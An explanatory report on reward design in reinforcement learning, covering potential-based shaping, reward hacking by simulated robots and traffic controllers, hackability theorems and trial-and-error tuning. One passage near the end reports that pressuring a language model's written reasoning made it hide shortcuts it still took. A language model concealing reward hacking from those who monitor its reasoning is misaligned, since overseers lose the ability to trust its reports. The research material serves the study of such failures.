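Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, five steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, which otherwise ends after 100 steps. Later rewards are not discounted. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal but no penalty for a step away from it.

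A robot that walks straight to the goal earns 5 in bonuses and 10 for arriving, a total of 15. A robot that steps forward and back earns 1 per round trip, so after 50 round trips it has collected 50 without reaching the goal.

A larger goal reward is an unreliable fix. It would have to exceed 45 before walking straight to the goal earned more than going back and forth, or 495 if runs lasted 1,000 steps. Even then, a robot that could see how much time was left would earn the most by going back and forth first and walking to the goal at the end.

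A penalty for every step stops the agent from looping only if the penalty is large enough. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a similar example with a penalty of 1 for each step and a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. The agent gains 2 for each step out and loses 1 for each step back, so it still gains reward from every loop.

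In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected reward for the roughly half of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty for the rest.

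### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without creating such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training.

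In the corridor, let the potential be the number of cells the robot is past its starting point, so that it is 0 at the start and 4 in the cell next to the goal. With no discounting (γ = 1), moving from potential 2 to potential 3 gives a reward of 1, and moving back gives −1. The round trip adds up to zero, and so does any longer loop that ends where it began.

The proof extends this cancellation to whole trajectories. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to a final state s_N. After discounting, the shaping rewards for the first three steps are:

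- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive part of each line cancels the negative part of the next. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Over the whole run, only the two ends remain:

return with shaping = return without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The robot cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the starting state is fixed before it acts. If the term for the final state is zero, shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of the policies and the differences between their returns. When chance affects the outcome, the same argument applies to average returns.

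Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only form certain to leave the best policy unchanged when designers make no assumptions about how the environment behaves or what it rewards. Other shaping terms may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show this separately.

Wiewiora gave another way to understand the result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it.

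### How the run has to end

The proof requires the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) to be zero. If a run never ends, discounting shrinks the term towards zero. If it does end, Grześ shows that the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero.

His counterexample has two possible endings. One has no reward but a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a discount factor of γ, an agent in a neighbouring state with zero potential would receive 1,000γ for entering the worthless ending and 100 + 10γ for entering the valuable one. It would choose the worthless ending whenever γ is above about 0.1.

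Reaching a time limit also counts as an ending. In the corridor, a robot could walk to the cell next to the goal, wait there until time ran out, and keep the 4 points of shaping reward it had earned on the way. Setting the final potential to zero removes those points. A robot that enters the goal also loses 4 points on its last step, but it keeps the 10 for arriving.

| Behaviour | Return without shaping | Return with one-way bonus | Return with potential-based shaping |
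|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Go back and forth for 100 steps | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Wait next to the goal | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Setting the potential to zero in the final state can discourage an agent from taking the last step. In this example, entering the goal still gives a reward of 10 − 4 = 6. If the neighbouring cell had a potential of 12, the step would give −2, and an agent early in training might learn to avoid the goal, even though the best policy would still enter it. Müller and Kudenko therefore cap the potential at 0.9 when the goal reward is 1.

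### What the proof leaves open

The proof is about which policy is best, but a learner with limited time may never find it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this on a 25-by-25 grid using an ideal potential, the true value of each state. Every optimal move had a shaped reward of zero, and every other move had a negative one.

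Even with this guidance, the learner failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps when its value estimates all started at 1 or all at −1. It learned quickly when they started at 0 or 0.01. With estimates of 1, every untried move looks better than a good move already tried, so the learner has to try them all. With estimates of −1, a poor move tried early can look better than the untried ones.

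Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative when a step brings only a small improvement. If γ is 0.99 and the current potential is 50, a step has to raise the potential by more than about 0.5 for the shaping reward to be positive. A robot that makes 100 decisions a second changes its state very little with each one, so it may receive penalties while it is making progress. These penalties cancel out over the run, so the proof still holds, but they can slow learning.

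Some researchers respond by leaving γ out of the shaping term. *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026), which trains a simulated infant to roll over, uses the plain difference between successive potentials. A little algebra shows what this changes:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is the safe form. The remainder rewards the controller for being in a state with high potential. At γ = 0.99, it adds 1 per cent of the potential to the reward on every step. This breaks the guarantee, although the effect is small unless the potential is large compared with the other rewards.

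### The two kinds of shaping on a running humanoid

The usual alternative is direct shaping, which rewards the robot at every step for being in a desirable state, whether or not its state has improved. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, compares direct and potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid learning to run. All policies received the same baseline reward, which gave up to 15 per step for following velocity commands and penalised falls, high torque and jerky actions. One set trained on this baseline alone, a second also received direct rewards for an upright body, a height of 0.6 m and well-aligned legs, and a third received the baseline plus the same three terms as potentials. The researchers left γ out of the potential terms because training was unstable with it.

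They trained ten policies of each kind. All three kinds reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The policies with potential terms scored slightly higher on the baseline reward and got there slightly sooner. Their variance between runs was also lower, at 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone.

Potential and direct terms differed more when the researchers varied each shaping term's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance changed little with potential terms, but large weights on direct terms produced policies that satisfied the shaping term and earned less of the baseline reward. This was especially true of the term for an upright body, because a runner naturally leans and sways.

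The reward table helps explain this. The tuned weight for the direct upright-body term was 5, so at ten times that weight the term contributed as much as 50 per step, more than three times the maximum for following commands. The potential-based version had a tuned weight of 1. At ten times that weight, its contributions still mostly cancelled over a run, leaving about 0.1 per step.

Direct shaping also influenced the final gait more strongly. Policies trained with it ran at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the target, while those trained with potential-based terms ran at 0.639 m.

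Under the baseline policies, the robot ran with its legs turned inwards and often failed in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this fault, and potential terms can do so without changing which policy is best. Jeon and colleagues suggest that inward-turned legs gave the robot sideways stability early in training, and that the gait then persisted. If so, the potential terms helped the learner avoid a poor gait that the baseline reward did not favour in the long run.

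The direct policies followed velocity commands at least as well as the others. The study covers one simulated robot and one task, so it doesn't establish how much tuning time engineers would save elsewhere.

### Why engineers still shape directly

Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential form where possible, but note that most successful work in robotics uses direct shaping. Direct shaping is still common in 2026. *FORGE* (2026), a system for agile humanoid walking, for example, directly rewards step timing, flat feet when standing and particular hand movements.

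Some of these terms describe behaviour the engineers want in the finished robot. If they want its arms to swing in a certain way, they need a term that makes policies with that swing score higher than others, which a potential would not do. Penalties for torque and jerky actions also specify wanted behaviour, and they depend on the robot's actions, while the standard potential depends only on its state. Calling all these terms "shaping" obscures the difference between helping a policy learn and specifying what it should do.

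Potentials that lead efficiently to good policies also remain difficult to design, according to *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), which adjusts the weights of auxiliary rewards during training. The humanoid comparison gives engineers little reason to expect much faster learning from using them. Direct shaping is common in driving research, and experts sometimes add shaping to tasks that a policy could learn without it.

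Recent tests show more clearly how direct shaping can fail when the guidance is wrong. In their robot-arm study, Müller and Kudenko showed pairs of camera images to a model that processes both pictures and text, and asked it which image was closer to the goal. They used the answers to train a network to score images. Adding the score directly to the success reward helped in some tasks but interfered with learning in three others, where errors in the score could lead the arm to settle on a worse policy. When they used the score as a potential instead, it outperformed the success reward alone in all seven tasks, though only slightly in two where the model's answers were no better than guessing. In a button-pressing task, it even outperformed a hand-written direct reward that used exact object positions.

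In a door-opening task, they also replaced the model with a simulated judge that always gave the wrong answer. The potential then slowed early learning, but the arm still learned to open the door.

In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot on four kinds of terrain. A language model compared the robot's trajectories, and a network learned from those comparisons to score the robot's states. Rewarding changes in the score worked much better than rewarding the score itself, but the same modification to two other automatically produced rewards often made training stall or become unstable.

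This experiment does not test the guarantee, because the change in score was the entire reward. If the formula had included γ and the final potential had been zero, all policies would have had the same return and the robot would have had nothing to learn. The formula left γ out, so policies that kept the score high still had higher returns.

Another option is to use direct shaping early and remove it later. In *SHOES* (2026), a four-legged robot learns to walk with direct shaping terms, then adapts to changed hardware with every shaping weight set to zero. When the researchers kept the terms during adaptation, the policy stood still or walked too cautiously. They reason that the original network, which they keep fixed, already contains the habits learned from those terms. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* instead describes reducing the terms gradually,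 and warns that abrupt changes can disrupt the critic's predictions or leave the policy suited to an intermediate goal.

### Tasks that no per-step reward can express

Potential-based shaping preserves the task that the original reward describes. However, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks no suitable Markov reward exists. Markov rewards depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, as most hand-written rewards do.

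Suppose an inspection robot reaches junction A and then junction B, and turns left or right at each. The designer wants one left turn and one right turn, in either order. The state records only which junction the robot has reached.

Left-then-right has to score higher than left-then-left. Both routes begin with the same turn, so turning right at B has to earn a higher reward than turning left. But right-then-left also has to score higher than right-then-right, so turning left at B has to earn a higher reward than turning right. No pair of rewards satisfies both conditions, and discounting doesn't help because it affects both turns at B equally.

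The designer can solve this by adding memory to the state. If the state at B includes the direction the robot turned at A, the reward can be 1 for turning the other way. Both acceptable routes then receive 1 and the other two receive 0. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues used the same technique for a grid on which an agent had to collect numbered flags in order. Their state included the flags the agent had already collected. Similarly, a reward that penalises a walking robot's accumulated velocity error needs a running total of that error in the state.

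Memory makes learning harder because it increases the number of states the learner has to tell apart. One record with two possible values can double that number, and ten such records can multiply it by 1,024. Designers therefore have to choose which parts of the past to record.

Such tasks also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. They also devised an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, but it requires a finite environment and a complete description of how it behaves, which engineers rarely have for a robot.

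*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which Markov rewards can express three further classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the designer cares about risk as well as the average result.

Abel and colleagues proved that a task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Engineers who use one reward table to train a robot on flat ground, stairs and rubble could therefore face a conflict that would not arise on any one terrain alone.

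## How policies exploit hand-written rewards

The simulated bicycle that circled its starting point was collecting exactly the reward its designers had written. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores highly on the written reward but does not do what the designer intended. A controller can do this without any knowledge of the intent, because training keeps any change that raises the return. Over millions of attempts, training reaches behaviours that the engineer never pictured. The formula may match the intent well for ordinary walking or driving, but training leads to the behaviour with the highest return, which can be very different.

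*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes two common causes of reward hacking. Designers misjudge how small rewards add up, as with a racing agent that loops through checkpoints for points and never finishes the race. They also mispredict which actions will earn the most, as when an agent exploits a bug in the simulator. In both cases the written reward is too high for some bad behaviour. A reward that is too low for some good behaviour is harder to notice, because the policy avoids that behaviour.

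### Three kinds of error in a traffic controller

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on nine deliberately flawed rewards. They call the flawed reward the proxy and compare it with a "true reward", which serves as the task metric. They sort the flaws into three kinds and illustrate them with a city whose goals are short commutes and little hard acceleration, since acceleration increases carbon emissions.

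The proxy can have the wrong weights. If it includes both commute time and acceleration but gives acceleration too little weight, the policy shortens commutes but causes more emissions than the city would accept.

A hand-written reward can also measure the wrong quantity. For example, average speed can be a poor substitute for commute time when cars from a side road merge onto a highway, even though faster traffic usually arrives sooner.

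Finally, the proxy can have the wrong scope. If measuring speed on every road is too expensive, a city might measure it only on highways. A policy could then raise the measured speed by pushing congestion onto local streets.

The merging example shows how a sensible substitute for the real goal can fail. In the simulation, the policy controlled the acceleration of some cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. When the reward was average speed, some policies merged smoothly, while others stopped a car on the ramp and left it there.

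A hypothetical example shows why stopping earns more. Suppose 19 cars are on a 2,200-metre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 cars slow to 22 m/s and take 100 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25 m/s and take 88 seconds, while the stopped car waits until the run ends at 600 seconds. Stopping raises the average speed from 22 to 23.75 m/s, even with the stopped car counted as zero, but it also raises the average travel time from 100 to about 114 seconds.

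### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Pan and colleagues tested the nine proxies in four settings: traffic, an epidemic in which the policy tightens or relaxes social distancing, the Atari game Riverraid, and a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of many sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

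| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed instead of commute time | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health penalty too small | Weight | No | No |
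| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Quantity | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Quantity | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, when the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the traffic task, for example, cars controlled by smaller networks merged, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp. An engineer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of the drop.

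As networks grew, the true reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy had the wrong weights and in three of the four where it measured the wrong quantities. The researchers chose the proxies by hand, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often real rewards fail. Network size was also only one measure of capability. With the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward did not fall as networks grew, but it fell when the researchers trained an agent for longer.

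Whether a result counts as reward hacking also depends on the choice of true reward. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took the viewpoint of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient with good insurance might prefer the result.

Checking that the proxy and the true reward are correlated does not reliably prevent exploitation. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy they examined. It was clearly positive in most cases, yet training on the proxy still reduced the true reward. The correlation describes only the sampled trajectories, and training moves the policy away from them.

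They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted one. Each detector was close to guessing on at least one task, where it gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one less than 60 per cent of the time.

These experiments date from 2022, and the trusted policies had as few as four units in a layer. Later work has reused the same tasks to study how to repair flawed rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a flawed proxy can produce a very poor policy even when only a few of its rewards need correcting. This suggests that engineers can often keep most of a hand-written reward, although they still have to find the errors.

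### Why an imperfect reward is rarely safe for every policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing a policy's expected proxy return can never lower its expected true return.

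One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. If the written reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

Now suppose the written reward gives 1 point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen. This omission is harmless if the robot follows a fixed plan, because across all eight combinations of rooms, a plan with a higher written reward never leaves fewer rooms clean than a plan with a lower one.

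That safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. Consider two policies:

| Policy | Written reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen, and toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The written reward now ranks the policies in the wrong order. The coin toss allows a kitchen plus half an attic, which no fixed plan offers.

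The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Simplifying a reward in a way that changes the ranking therefore makes it hackable, unless the result is trivial. Adding a correctly built potential-based shaping term is safe by this standard because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

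The proof relies on the return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, where the weights are the rewards. With two different sets of rewards, some change in these frequencies usually raises one return and lowers the other.

Suppose an engineer wants to reward speed − 0.1 × effort but writes speed − 0.05 × effort. If the robot can gain one unit of speed for 15 extra units of effort, the written reward rises by 0.25 and the intended one falls by 0.5. The same conflict occurs whenever an extra unit of speed takes between 10 and 20 extra units of effort. If policies can vary continuously, training can make such trades in very small steps.

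The theorem still holds when only policies within any fixed margin of the best return are considered, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is an unhackable proxy that is non-trivial and ranks the policies differently from the original reward, although it may not be a simplification of the original. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that proof. For example, if the list has only two policies and the original reward prefers one, a non-trivial proxy must either match that ranking or reverse it, so no such proxy exists. The result for finite lists is of little help to engineers who train neural networks, because a network's parameters vary continuously.

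The theorem counts every reversal, however small, so it does not show that training will find a harmful policy. It even counts cases where an excellent policy has a low written reward and training would be unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and restrict their proofs to environments with finitely many states and actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive and proposes another, based on how strongly the proxy and the true reward correlate under an ordinary starting policy. For an engineer, the theorem mainly shows that leaving minor terms out of a reward is not safe in general, and the finished policy still needs its own test.

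### High scores for hopping, rocking and pressing too hard

The reference rewards that come with benchmark tasks have the same weakness, even though experts wrote them and many researchers use them. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reported a study in which people watched videos of trained policies and rated them on two five-point scales. One scale measured whether the policy had completed the task, and the other, called naturalness, measured whether it had done so in the way the rater expected.

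The clearest failures came from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Its reference walking reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a speed close to 1 m/s and low effort. The crawling reward replaces the posture term with terms for a low body and a position inside a tunnel. Neither reward has a term for how the limbs should move. Of 67 learned policies, 9 exceeded 75 per cent of the reference reward. The raters judged all 9 unnatural, and the videos show robots flailing forward.

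An unusual gait could be a quirk of the learning algorithm, so the researchers also wrote two controllers by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned a reference reward comparable to that of the learned policies, so the weakness is in the reward. Multiplying the reward terms stops a policy from making up for a failed component with a good one, but these results show that it gives no protection when the formula leaves out what the designer cares about.

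The study was small, and its two raters had co-written the paper. They did not know which method had produced each video, but they knew the study's purpose. They gave the lowest naturalness score in 70 of 73 HumanoidBench ratings, so policies with low reference rewards looked unnatural too. The result shows that a high reference reward does not guarantee a natural gait, but it cannot show that pursuing a higher reward makes the gait worse. The policies also trained on rewards written by language models, not on the reference reward, although some methods used the reference reward to choose between candidates.

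A more dangerous example comes from Assistax, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm helps a patient. A policy for scratching an itch scored at least 75 per cent of the reference reward, but once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this would cause severe pain. Unlike the walking reward, this reference reward included terms for contact force, yet the policy still earned a high score. The same policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents human preferences.

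Watching a video would not reliably have revealed the problem. On Assistax, the raters' judgements of task completion correlated only weakly with the benchmark score (0.36). At the available camera distance, the raters often could not see whether the tool was touching its target or how hard it was pressing.

### The repair cycle

When engineers see an exploit, they usually edit the reward to remove the unwanted incentive and retrain. The new policy may exploit the reward in another way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this process can eventually work but is slow and depends on expertise that many designers lack.

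Fixing one exploit can lead to another. In an invented example, an engineer wants a two-legged robot to pick up its feet, so the reward includes a bonus of 1 at each time step for every foot in the air. The robot learns to hop on one leg. The engineer adds a penalty for loading the legs unevenly, and the retrained robot jumps with both feet together. The table gives average rewards per time step.

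| Behaviour | Command tracking | Foot bonus | Total before penalty | Uneven-loading penalty | Total after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Hopping on one leg | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1 | 2.0 |
| Jumping with both legs | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

Jumping already scored higher than walking before the repair, but training produced hopping because it scored higher still. Once the penalty lowered hopping's score, training produced jumping instead. A third penalty, for having both feet in the air, might work, but every added term needs a weight and may create a new incentive.

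A better repair would change the faulty term, which counts feet in the air although the engineer wanted the feet to take turns. Suppose the bonus is 1 only when exactly one foot is up. Walking still gets 0.8 from it, hopping gets 0.5 because the hopping foot is on the ground half the time, and jumping gets nothing. The totals are then 2.6 for walking, 2.0 for hopping and 1.8 for jumping, without any extra penalty.

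*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) documents the repair of a simulated humanoid that crept forward whenever it was commanded to stand still. Its reward for following the command used an exponential kernel, which still gave 85 per cent of the maximum reward at a drift of 0.2 m/s.

Increasing the weight of this term would not have removed the drift completely, because the kernel is flat at its peak. A drift of 0.01 m/s lowers the kernel's value by only 0.0004. If creeping makes balancing even slightly easier, and that benefit grows in proportion to the speed, the benefit exceeds the loss at small enough speeds. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 times the drift speed, active only when the command was to stand still. At 0.01 m/s the penalty is 0.015, nearly 40 times the kernel's loss. The measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

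Before adding a penalty, engineers need to check that the reward is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of teaching exercises, includes one in which an agent can end its run by entering a pit. With a reward of 20 for the pit, entering it is the best policy under the written reward, and the agent learned to do so in all ten training runs. With a reward of 5, entering the pit is not the best policy, but an insufficiently trained agent may do so anyway. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the first requires a change to the reward and the second requires better training. *Q-Learning Lab* acknowledges that its designers initially mistook the second case for reward hacking.

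They could tell the cases apart because their example was small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. That is rarely possible for a robot, so engineers can spend a long time revising a reward that isn't causing the problem. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration to get the humanoid to lift one leg by imitating a hand-designed movement. Each change affected the quantity it targeted, but the robot never stood on one leg. The designed movement placed the robot's centre of mass 0.21 metres to the side of its supporting foot, so any robot that copied it would have fallen over. When Bora made the movement lean towards the supporting leg and sent it directly to the motors, without the policy, the raised foot stayed off the ground throughout.

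Training against a behaviour can also hide it without stopping it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small language-model training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in that reasoning, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, according to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

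### What component scores reveal and what they miss

Named components can make an exploit quicker to fix by showing where its reward comes from. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends examining them one by one when a policy misbehaves. In the hopping example, the foot bonus is almost twice what walking would earn and command tracking is lower than it should be, so an engineer who sees both numbers knows which term to correct.

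This works only for terms in the formula. Bora's humanoid had a waist joint. For training on rough ground, Bora removed the penalty on that joint, following a configuration for a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then twisted to its 45-degree limit and stayed there for every step of the run. Because the reward had no term for the waist, no component score could have shown the problem.

The twisted policy scored better on the other statistics. It earned a reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8 per cent of runs, compared with 25.7 and 5.3 per cent for the corrected one. An engineer choosing by the logged numbers would have kept the twisted policy. Bora eventually made the waist angle part of the operator's command and rewarded the robot for matching it.

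Scores for existing terms can also mislead if they are averages. In the leg-lifting task, the lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees, but the logged error was only about 4 degrees. The log averaged the error over ten joints and the whole movement, and the hip was far off in only one part of the movement. Bora recommends also recording the largest error and checking the outcome directly, such as whether the foot has left the ground.

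Random exploration during training can also distort the scores. In the same task, a measure of foot height reached 61 to 69 per cent of its target, but the policy did not lift the foot at all when it ran without random variation. Random ankle commands had tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised its centre of mass while the foot still carried weight. Engineers therefore need to score the policy without random variation before they conclude that it has learned a skill.

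To catch missing terms, Bora proposes that every joint the policy controls should have a term in the reward, either a penalty or a target. An engineer can check this from the formula before training, and this check would have caught the twisted waist. But a list of joints covers only the robot's body, so it would not prompt an engineer to add a term for a scratched floor or a frightened bystander.

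## What trial-and-error tuning costs and how it misleads

Engineers tune a reward in rounds. They write the formula, train a policy, watch it move, look for the cause of any fault, edit the formula and train again.

Changing a reward weight takes seconds. Training takes minutes or days, but the engineer can do something else in the meantime. Watching the trained controller and diagnosing its faults takes the engineer's time, and it is hard to predict how much because a fault may lie in the reward, the simulator or the learning algorithm.

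### Seventy runs for one simulated robot

Few projects publish a record of every round of tuning. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) provides one for a simulated four-legged robot learning to follow velocity commands on rough ground. A person chose the broad direction, and an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, did most of the work, which included reading logs, editing rewards and terrain, and starting and stopping runs. The project took more than 70 runs, in 14 batches, on four GPUs.

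Much of the early effort went into working out why runs kept freezing, a fault unrelated to the reward. The agent varied the starting positions, the simulator's memory settings and the number of simulated robots before it found, in the sixth batch, that terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes was the likely cause. Until then, the freezes made it hard to tell whether a reward change had helped. Some runs still froze afterwards, and the eleventh batch was the first in which every run finished.

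In the seventh batch, the agent copied four reward terms from public code, including one for a diagonal gait and one for left-right symmetry. Some of the penalties were too harsh, and the policies trained with them collapsed immediately. Every run ended when the robot's body hit the ground. Milder penalties brought the velocity error down to 0.29 in the eighth batch. Four more batches reduced it to 0.263, and the last two brought no further gain. The later policy had also trained for about twice as many iterations, so the reward changes may not account for the whole improvement.

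Khandelwal and Gupta also report that the average reward rose from about 7 to 116. This is a poor measure of progress because the agent changed the reward's terms and weights in between, and the same behaviour can score higher under a new formula.

### Why engineers cannot test every combination

Even ten weights are too many to search exhaustively. With five values for each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. At 15 minutes a run, testing them all on one GPU would take nearly 280 years.

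Changing one weight at a time takes far fewer runs. It needs one run for the starting values and four more for each weight, or 41 in total, which would finish in about ten hours. But the best value of one weight often depends on the others. In the earlier example of a robot that can walk, shuffle or stand, the effort penalty had a weight of 0.1, and shuffling scored higher than walking once the survival bonus exceeded 0.275. Without the effort penalty, that threshold would be 0.75. A bonus of 0.5 therefore favours shuffling with the penalty and walking without it, and an engineer who tested the bonus with only one effort weight would miss this.

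Results also vary between training runs that use the same reward, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each reward. Jeon and colleagues, for example, trained ten policies for each kind of shaping they compared. Doing the same for each reward here would increase the 41 runs to 410.

Engineers have little theory to guide this trial and error. The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes how engineers define each component and tune each weight by hand, without general rules for choosing the components.

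Many combinations of weights may work. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) studied rewards for simulated human arm movements. Without an effort term in the reward, the weight on distance to the target could vary a thousandfold with hardly any effect. With an effort term, too large a weight caused the task to fail, and the workable range depended on the formula for effort. The study concludes that designers who follow basic principles can choose from a fairly wide range of weights, although they may still need a few rounds of adjustment. This helps explain how engineers can find a usable reward in dozens of runs when there are millions of combinations.

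### What faster training does not save

Training times range from minutes to days across projects. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoid robots in a quarter of an hour on a single consumer GPU, with rough ground, random pushes and variations in the robot's mass and friction. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) report that a full agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 takes about ten days to train on one data-centre GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

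Fifty consecutive runs would take 12.5 hours for the humanoid and 500 days for the racing agent. Ma and colleagues therefore cut their trial runs to a fifth of the full length. They acknowledge that the policies had probably not finished learning, so the shorter runs give weaker evidence about the reward.

Even when a training run takes only 15 minutes, an engineer has to watch the resulting policy to catch problems such as a twisted waist or a dragging foot. One GPU can produce 32 policies in an eight-hour day. Faster training doesn't prevent wrong diagnoses either. Bora's seven attempts to make a humanoid lift its leg would still have failed if each had taken a minute, because the robot was copying a movement that would make it fall over.

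Tests on the physical robot add more work. Seo and colleagues describe how these tests reveal differences from the simulation, such as inaccurate sensors or forces the simulator leaves out. Engineers then have to correct the simulator and train again, repeating this until the policy is reliable.

### Rewards that suit only one learning setup

A reward that engineers have edited until one policy looks right may work only with the setup they used. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls this reward overfitting. It defines a reward as overfit if another reward would do worse in the setup the engineer tested but better across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

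Most practitioners design rewards by trial and error, which carries this risk. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward. A review they cite found that every autonomous driving paper it covered had done the same.

They tested for overfitting in Hungry Thirsty, a modified version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues used. The task metric is still the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, and a thirsty agent still cannot eat. Each run lasts 200 steps. At each step, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. It is hungry after any step on which it does not eat.

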